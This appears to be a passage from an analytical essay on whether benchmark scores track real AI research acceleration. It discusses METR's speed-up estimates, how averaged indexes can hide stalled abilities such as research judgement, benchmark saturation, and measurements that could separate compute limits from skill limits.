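But a constant gap between scores and usefulness wouldn't explain why scores have started rising faster. If scores had always exaggerated real progress by the same proportion, the pace of real progress would have doubled too. Lambert's objection holds only if the gap has widened, perhaps because agents now do more of the optimising. METR's estimate is 1.4 when all developers are included, so the result depends on which models are counted, and METR considers the link between the scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. The increase in Claude's share of the work counts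 against the other half of Lambert's argument, that agents would soon level off at research, although Claude's research work is still supervised.

### What the scores leave out

The indexes consist mainly of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or an examiner can check. Suppose an index averages ten abilities that each used to improve by one point a year. If nine of them now improve by 2.1 points a year and the tenth doesn't improve at all, the index grows 1.89 times as fast as before. That is nearly the speed-up that METR found, and the average would hide the stalled ability. Abilities that are hard to check, such as choosing research directions or inventing a new training method, may not be in the index at all. The agents in InnovationEval did badly at inventing a new training method.

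But better scores come from the company's whole research process, which includes judgements that no benchmark tests. If one of those kinds of judgement had failed, Anthropic could not have improved its models twice as fast. The scores therefore show that hard-to-check tasks have not stopped research so far.

That reply works as long as people can do the tasks that AI can't. A few experienced researchers may be able to choose directions for twice as much research as before, but not for twenty times as much. If AI stopped improving at those tasks, overall progress would slow only once the researchers had no time to spare, possibly long after the stall began. Research aimed at checkable tasks may also need less of this judgement than research on how models will behave in unfamiliar situations, so the index could keep rising quickly while the harder kind of research made little progress.

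The benchmarks are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure as public models improve. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated: models already get most of the answers right, so even a much better model can gain only a few points.

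To detect a stall, a company would have to measure stages of research separately instead of relying on one average. Several measurements could also tell a shortage of compute from a lack of skill:

| What to measure | If compute is the limit | If AI's skill is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Finished designs wait for free chips | Chips wait while people decide what to test |
| Researchers' time | Mostly spent waiting for results | Shifts to the tasks AI does badly |
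| Giving one team ten times the chips | Its progress speeds up a lot | Its progress barely changes |
| Giving agents ten times the inference compute | They solve many more problems | They fail at the same ones |

Data on how researchers spend their time would be the easiest to start with. In Kwa's model, the share of time they now spend coding is enough to estimate the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. If that share had fallen from a half to about a sixth, other tasks would be a strong bottleneck. If it hadn't changed, researchers could replace other work with code fairly easily. Kwa calls for companies to collect better data of this kind, since the amount of research the code made possible can't be measured from the number of lines alone.

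Companies would also need to repeat tests of research judgement for years. They could give each new model unpublished research problems, each with the results available at the time, and ask which direction to pursue. Researchers would then follow several of the suggestions, including some that the model ranked low, and compare the results. If scores stayed flat through several generations while AECI kept rising, that would be direct evidence of a stall. The test would need many problems to distinguish good judgement from luck, and some answers would come only after a large training run.

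METR saw some of the relevant evidence, including data on pre-training, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each, but it did not publish speed-ups for each stage. Anthropic could release these as ratios without describing the methods behind them. If pre-training had sped up by a factor of 1.2 and reinforcement learning by a factor of 4, for instance, the ratios would show a large difference in tractability that an average would hide, and researchers could test whether more chips would reduce it.
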